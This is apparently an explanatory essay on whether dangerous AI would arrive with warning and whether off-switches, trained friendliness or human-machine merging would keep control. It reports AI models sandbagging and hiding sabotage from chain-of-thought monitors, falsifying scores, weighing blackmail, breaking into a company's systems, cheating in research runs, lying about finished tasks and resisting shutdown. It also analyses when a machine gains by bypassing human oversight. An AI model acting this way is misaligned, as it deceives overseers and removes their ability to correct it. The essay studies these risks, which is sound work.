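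Companies have reasons to withhold these figures. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Independent inspectors could see the underlying data without publishing it, as METR did, but governments would need inspectors at every leading company to learn whether Anthropic is unusual.

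## Would dangerous machines arrive gradually, with warning?

Kaku's remedies work only if people recognize a dangerous machine while they can still outwit it. He expects software to progress irregularly, which could prevent them from recognizing the danger in time. So far, overall progress in AI has been rapid but smooth, which supports Kaku's case. However, some individual skills have appeared so abruptly that they were hard to predict from the overall trend.

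### Jumps in older technologies

Katja Grace (2020) and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, to help judge how likely one would be in AI. They measured each jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to cover the same ground:

size of jump in years = (new level − level the old trend predicted) / yearly progress on the old trend

If the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 meters a year, a new bridge with a span 600 meters above the trend would be a jump of 120 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth more than 100 years of progress, and robust if it was clear no matter how they drew the earlier trend.

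AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) found ten events with large, robust jumps across 37 trends, among them the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge, which had almost twice the span of any earlier bridge. It counts another 53 events with smaller or less robust jumps, of which only five were robust and worth at least ten years of progress.

AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that its sample was heavily skewed towards large jumps because the researchers had gone looking for them, so ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common such jumps are. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It gives a rough guess that about four would survive closer study, and adds that even that 8% might be too high. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from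 AI Impacts, puts the default chance of a jump quite low and finds the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

Whether a jump appears depends on the measure. Discover magazine reported that early nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

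A theory can provide warning of a jump even when the trend doesn't. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, six years before anyone exploded one. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which abilities the next model will gain, so they depend much more on trends and tests.

### A straight line that climbs steeply

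The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that each five-point gain has roughly doubled the length of benchmark task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At 14 points a year, task length therefore grows about sevenfold a year, and at 16.4 points almost tenfold.

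This makes AI Impacts' reassuring history less relevant. In AI, a jump of ten years' progress would be about 140 points, or 28 doublings, enough to go from tasks that take a person one minute to tasks that take 500 years. A jump of one year's progress would be too small for AI Impacts to call even moderate, but it would multiply the length of tasks AI can do by seven or more at once. Machines could therefore cause a great deal of trouble without a jump large enough for historians of technology to notice.

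Growth in training computation has helped keep the line straight. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Even fourfold annual growth gives a millionfold increase in ten years, compared with a hundredfold increase under Kaku's version of Moore's law. Most of the extra growth came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, which they can do whether or not each chip improves.

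In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found no very large jump in AI progress, even though several developers had trained models much bigger than GPT-4, which could have produced sudden leaps. He had seen good arguments that models would be handling eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than in the past.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the trend line has since bent upwards at Anthropic, where METR's finding that the pace has doubled rests partly on three unreleased models. Such a bend is more gradual than a jump, but observers can recognize it only after several models have landed above the old line.

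### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR has a more intuitive measure of ability, the time horizon. To calculate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone or how well it does other kinds of work.

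*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth was faster after 2024, but the measured rate depends on the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when it enlarged its collection of tasks.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its tasks had become too easy for the best models, which people most needed to understand, so small choices in the analysis could noticeably change those models' results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

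The time-horizon measure was never precise enough to detect small steps. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always reflect the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that mastered them would appear to leap from 3 minutes to 30 after improving only a little. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires much more improvement.

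In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

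AI also does worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based forecasts would put both figures at several hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

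Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates for two lengths of task in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough check of this claim.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
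| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The fit is weak because it rests on two data points, the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. Still, the calculation may explain why Naam and the forecasters can disagree about the same company.

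The relevant horizon depends on the danger. An employer needs a model that works reliably, but a criminal who can try again needs only an occasional success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon. Even so, a model could become useful to attackers before it is dependable enough for most businesses. That weakens Christiano's argument that companies will sell less capable versions, and so alert the world, before a dangerous machine exists.

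### How a smooth average hides a sharp step

If an index averages ten skills, and each month models go from 0 to 100% on one skill while making no progress on the others, the index rises by exactly ten points a month. Someone who cares only about the seventh skill to be mastered, such as breaking into a bank's computers, sees no progress for six months and then a jump from 0 to 100% in the seventh.

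Steady progress in one skill can also produce a sudden jump in ability if the skill requires many actions in a row. The table shows the chance of completing a 100-step task when a single error ruins it.

| Success on each step | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.003% | 0.6% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 90% |

As a machine's accuracy on each step rises from 95% to 99.5%, it goes from almost always failing a task with many steps to usually completing it. Observers who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, though measuring accuracy on each step would have warned them of it. The success rate would rise less steeply for models that can notice and correct their errors.

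Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose about as abruptly. This test from the ARC Prize Foundation consists of interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of the games. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September under the same standard conditions. At its usual rate, the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen by only six or seven points in that time.

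The July result gave some warning, but it came only six weeks before the score doubled again. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the same model also reached 99.9% with added software that used OpenAI's methods for managing its working memory. A dangerous ability could therefore appear after developers have trained and checked a model, when somebody builds better software around it.

An even larger step may have come in mathematics. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

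Within about a week of that report, American security agencies and several large technology companies were responding to recent advances in cryptography by urging a rapid move to post-quantum codes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, treated this as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody has considered, but he was still waiting for the facts to become clear. If AI did help break a widely used code, that would be a dangerous step in a single skill.

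### Why machines don't fit the animal ladder

DeepMind's Go program was an early sign that machines don't gain abilities in the same order as animals. An animal's abilities evolved together because it needs all of them to survive. A monkey can plan, climb, recognize its rivals and find food, so knowing that an animal is a monkey is enough to guess most of what it can do. A language model needs only the abilities that its training rewards, and developers can most easily reward abilities that produce answers a computer can check.

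AI abilities are very uneven, even within one job. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. An engineer who planned to install Kaku's chip once a machine was as intelligent as a monkey would not be able to tell when a machine with such uneven abilities had reached that point.

Machines can also become dangerous before they have the whole bundle of abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a security test. That same year, METR's staff found AI-designed evaluations useless. The incident partly supports Kaku, because it was a serious warning from machines that people could still stop. But the agents excelled at one dangerous skill without having anything like a monkey's general competence.

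### The old forecasts so far

| Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | Wrong. Nobody had built one. |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Still open. It did not come before 2005. |
| Kurzweil (2005): human-level machines by 2029 | Still open. Models surpass most people at some tasks and fail at others. |
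| Kaku (2011): Moore's law slows, and perhaps stops, around 2020 to 2025 | Half right. It slowed but did not stop. |
| Kaku (2010): machines as smart as monkeys, probably, by 2100 | Not due, and hard to score because machines are so uneven. |

Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds written conversations and tries to tell the machine from the person. Whether one has passed depends on how the test is run. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder for a machine to pass.

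Kaku was fairly accurate about chips. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2023 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling closer to every three years than every two. But Kaku expected this slowdown to delay the machines, and AI improved greatly during the years he had in mind. He didn't foresee that developers would get around the slowdown with larger data centers.

Good's forecast was wrong in the other direction, so the record shows no consistent bias towards early or late dates. It does show that a forecaster can be right about one input and still get the outcome wrong.

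### What today's forecasters are predicting

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
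| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and update them. Its question about weakly general AI mostly concerns written tests and a video game, while its question about general AI also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The robot requirement helps explain why the forecast dates for the two questions are about four years apart.

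The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. It set a high bar: the machine must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation covered. The superforecasters estimated that this would happen in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

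AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. Machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every job, yet the respondents put the first development in 2047 and the second in 2116. Such answers are better evidence that researchers hadn't settled on a view than of when either development will happen.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, is unusual in checking its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, an event the scenario places 20 months after publication would take about 31 months, and its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project put the takeoff slightly later, between mid-2028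 and mid-2030, because it expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

Then METR published its findings on Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress there about 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons can be right, because the earlier one averaged over benchmarks and other quantities, while the later one covered only how much AI speeds up research. The rest of the scenario depends on that speedup, so all the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance before 2029.

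This change is based largely on one investigation of one company. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a machine in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even most people who fear an AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

Earlier forecasts from the project also relied a good deal on judgment about how long a horizon AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one because a new model impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change brings the forecast date forward by only about six months. The bigger weakness is that perhaps no finite horizon marks the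 point at which AI can replace programmers, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

None of these forecasts directly indicates whether there would be warning, because a machine could arrive in 2050 after a sudden jump in capability, or in 2028 after gradual progress that everyone had watched.

### Who sees the warning first

People who study AI full-time have failed to anticipate even smooth progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how a METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and by February considered those about software engineering much too conservative. METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

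Progress that looks gradual to an AI company's staff can look sudden to a government that sees only the products on sale, because outsiders learn about new models later. The three unreleased models in METR's report finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express, but the public learned what they implied only in November. If task length doubles every four months, the first of them could by then have been a full doubling behind the best models.

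Outsiders also can't check much of the warning for themselves, as Anthropic's cuts to the evidence in METR's report showed. Access for investigators like METR still depends largely on company policy, as Mother Jones points out. At present, the first people to notice that machines had become dangerous would be the employees of a few competing companies and any evaluators those companies let in. Kaku assumes that people in general will notice.

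## Would a shut-off, friendly design or merging keep people in control?

People who recognize a dangerous machine in time still need a remedy that works on it. Kaku suggests installing a shut-off chip, designing machines to be friendly, or merging people with machines. Developers already monitor their models and train them to behave well, and surgeons have connected a few patients' brains to computers. But nobody has tried these remedies on a machine more capable than people.

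### What the chip would need

When Kaku proposed the chip to Big Think, he was thinking of robots that each have a brain to put it in. For the chip to work, three conditions have to hold:

1. The chip, or a person watching the machine, can recognize a dangerous intention before the machine acts on it.
2. The machine doesn't disable the chip or talk people out of using it.
3. Someone is able and willing to switch the machine off and keep it off.

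### Reading a machine's intentions

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use other AI systems to search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this check as valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage.

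OpenAI based these findings mostly on tests in which it pushed the model to hide. It saw no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning will raise fewer flags if the model reveals less, so part of this improvement may not be real.

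Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to detect ideas that a model hasn't written down. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer until it can choose the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses 1,000 texts to measure how small changes to the numbers in one layer affect the words the model might produce, then or later. The researchers can use the average effect to translate that layer's numbers into a ranked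 list of words the model is inclined to use.

The researchers tested whether these words play a part in the model's reasoning by changing them. They first asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared on the internal list, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

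Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples closer to what Kaku's chip would have to do. One model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared on its internal list as it typed the false values. Researchers had trained another model to sabotage code, and its list included "secretly" and "fraud" even when the code it wrote looked unremarkable.

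A suspicious word does not always mean a dangerous intention, though. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive. "Blackmail" and "leverage" appeared on its list, but it never made a threat. A chip that reacted to those words would have switched off a model that was behaving well. The list also included "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed this and similar words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behavior may therefore have depended partly on recognizing the test.

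False alarms are a serious problem when dangerous intentions are rare. Suppose a detector flags every dangerous intention but raises a false alarm in one task out of 1,000. If ten tasks in a million involve a dangerous intention, the detector will raise about 1,010 alarms, and only ten will be real. An operator who must investigate each alarm may soon start to ignore them.

The new method also misses ideas that don't correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on another model, which makes the basic result more credible. For now, the method is more useful for helping researchers investigate a model than for triggering an automatic switch.

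### The off-switch game

Recognizing a dangerous plan helps little if the machine can prevent people from stopping it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

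Suppose the robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Its options have these average values:

- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait for a person who always judges rightly:** 0.6 × 10 = 6
- **Wait for a person who judges wrongly 40% of the time:** 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.4

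Waiting is best because the person knows something the robot doesn't. If the person presses the switch, the action would probably have been harmful, so a robot that wants to help has no reason to resist. In this example, the person's judgment is useful even if it is wrong up to about 43% of the time. Above that rate, the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The danger increases as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs are still 10 and −20, but the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good varies.

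| Estimated chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain of its aim gains nothing by deferring to a person, even one with perfect judgment, and it loses whenever the person makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, in a model where people make mistakes, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

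Sometimes it's right for a machine to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine far more capable than people might see adults the same way. If it rarely made mistakes and knew that people often did, the same reasoning would lead it to ignore adults too.

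Developers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

A machine can also have good reason not to ask when it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has to delete files on a computer running version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the person knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely.

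| | Computer runs 1.0 | Computer runs 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the old version | +3 | −1 |
| Code for the new version | −5, because the computer crashes | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code and should approve it only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code, because the person can then infer from a question that the code is new. If the assistant could explain which code it had, always asking would raise the average to 2. Machines that can explain their plans clearly therefore have less reason to act without permission.

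All these results assume that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person. A machine that is uncertain about the wrong question can still resist being shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine that has to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and study their reactions to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because shutting down would prevent it from satisfying them.

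### Machines that accept correction

Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction by its makers. Such a machine tolerates or assists attempts to change it or switch it off, and it doesn't deceive its makers. If safety measures break, it repairs them or at least reports the failure. It also preserves its makers' ability to correct it, including by making sure that any new machines it builds are corrigible.

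Designers could reward a machine for shutting down when someone presses a button, but it is hard to choose the size of the reward. Suppose the machine expects to earn 100 points if it carries on running. If shutting down earns 20, it could gain 80 by keeping people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 150, it could gain 50 by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both motives, and even then the machine has no reason to keep the button working.

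The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under certain assumptions about how a machine makes choices, it will try to prevent the button press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome with one.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training machines to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such a machine would rather build ten chairs by Friday than five. But it would have no preference between ten chairs by this Friday and thirty by the next, so it would have no reason to resist being shut down a week earlier. According to *The Shutdown Problem*, developers could train a machine this way by giving it a lower reward if it repeatedly chooses futures of the same length.

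Another proposal is to make shutdown the machine's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such a machine would switch itself off as soon as it could escape human control, so its escape would do no harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that it might manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. The paper replies that this problem is not so serious.

Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is as likely as these researchers fear. A machine may have several goals, and if it also cares about human welfare, it has a reason to shut down before it causes a catastrophe. He compares this to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. He also argues that the proposed solutions would make machines considerably less useful. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, but clearer instructions have often reduced or removed the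 resistance. According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive study involved no task in which a model could do significant harm.

Someone must also be able to press the button. Unlike a robot with one body, a language model is a file that can run as thousands of copies in several data centers, so switching off one computer doesn't stop the copies on the others. The person in charge has to judge quickly and accurately, and may hesitate if a hospital or power grid depends on the machine. Every maker would also have to install the chip.

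Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to the chip, which they compare to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They think it unwise to build a machine that has an incentive to resist its makers and then rely on a barrier to stop it. Vinge distrusted physical confinement for much the same reason. They would rather build a machine that never has that incentive, which is close to Kaku's second remedy.

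### Friendly design, by rules and by training

Asimov's robots follow Three Laws, which he set out in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

Asimov's laws are easy to state but hard to program. They don't define "harm", and nearly every medical treatment or car journey carries some risk of it. Even in his stories, the laws often produce strange behavior. In "Runaround", a robot circles a pool of selenium because a casual order to fetch some exactly balances its unusually strong drive to protect itself. Soares and colleagues make a similar criticism of any list of penalties for forbidden behavior. If a machine benefits from deceiving people, a penalty for deception gives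 it a reason to look for a method that the definition doesn't cover.

Modern developers rely mainly on examples and judgments of good behavior. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano among them, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A program learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their choices:

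chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the program predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The robot then practiced whatever earned a high score. After about 900 comparisons, it had learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in rules. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots.

The drawback is that a machine learns to do what people approve of, and people can be mistaken. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the ball. Chatbots trained on human approval may likewise flatter users or agree with their mistakes.

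There is good evidence that training can reduce the failures researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten such failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For up to 48 hours, Claude repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores.

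The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For instance, a model that improves from 40% to 91% has closed 85% of the gap. Anthropic reports that Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, and 85% for deception. They also helped on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers also proposed methods, and those for deception closed 20% of the gap on average. But the comparison favors Claude, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

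In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This supports the hope that each generation of machines can help make the next one safe. However, Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and some failures may be too rare or too new for any test to measure.

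Chen and colleagues also found that the automated researchers had cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. In some, Claude resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others it hid that it had used forbidden data. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models. Astra's reasoning has already become harder to monitor.

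In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could fail even if no machine deliberately sabotages it. Developers can't safely give a powerful machine the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to judge its character from indirect tests, and they may judge wrongly without noticing. Machines trained to produce research that people approve of will tend to make the mistakes people are least likely to catch.

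Tests that share a flaw can also give false confidence. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but one in ten if they all fail for the same reason. Copies of the same AI system are likely to share blind spots, so a large number of studies by them may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

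Current models also have serious lapses, even though they behave well on average. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing a task in 29% of samples. Training has made models better behaved but not reliably honest, and it's much less certain to work on machines whose mistakes people can't recognize.

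### Merging with machines

Answering a Big Think reader, Kaku said that people would one day have robots as smart as themselves and asked, "Why not enhance ourselves?" In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes in more detail how people might keep up with their machines. He expects that in the 2030s, tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect the outer layer of the brain to computers elsewhere, and that human intelligence will have grown about a millionfold by 2045. He regards the extra computing power as a new part of the human mind, much like the phones people already rely on to remember things.

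Present devices are far from this. In 2023, a team at Stanford reported that implants had decoded a paralyzed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. With a large vocabulary, the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024, Neuralink, which Musk co-founded, reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. These devices are valuable to people who can't speak or move, but they don't yet give healthy people an advantage over a keyboard.

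Better electrodes may not help as much as Kurzweil expects, because the brain may be the bottleneck. In 2025, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, even though their senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, but each keystroke carries only about one bit because letters in English text are fairly predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in people playing video games and solving puzzles. They concluded that a brain implant would also communicate at about this speed, and that a telephone would do just as well.

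Their estimate covers what people deliberately choose or do, so an implant might still help in other ways, such as restoring a lost memory. Kurzweil could also reply that most of the extra thinking would happen outside the original brain and would not have to pass through the bottleneck. But then the computer would be doing nearly all the thinking, and it would be less clear in what sense the person had become more intelligent.

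The slower, human partner might then stop mattering. For some years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person working with a computer could play better than a computer alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. If the same happened in business or war, companies and armies that waited for their human members would lose to rivals that didn't. The difference in speed is already large. If 1,000 copies of a language model each wrote 50 words a second, a person would need about 500 days without sleep to read one hour's output.

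But people don't need to match a machine's speed to control it. A captain can direct a large ship with a few short orders, and approving or rejecting a plan takes only one bit. At 10 bits a second, a person could in principle choose among 1,024 options every second. Understanding what each option would do is harder. As in the off-switch game, a person who often misjudges a machine's plans is a poor safeguard. A faster connection would improve that judgment only if the machine explained its plans honestly, so merging would still depend on friendly design.

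## Have societies held back a technology before?

Nobody can promise that a shut-off device, friendly design or merging would work on a superintelligence, so it may be safer not to build one yet. Scientists and governments have held back several valuable technologies without totalitarian rule, though one great power secretly broke a major treaty almost from the day it signed. This record doesn't fully support either Vinge, who thought rivalry would defeat any such restraint, or Kurzweil, who thought only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop technological progress.

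### A pause in gene splicing

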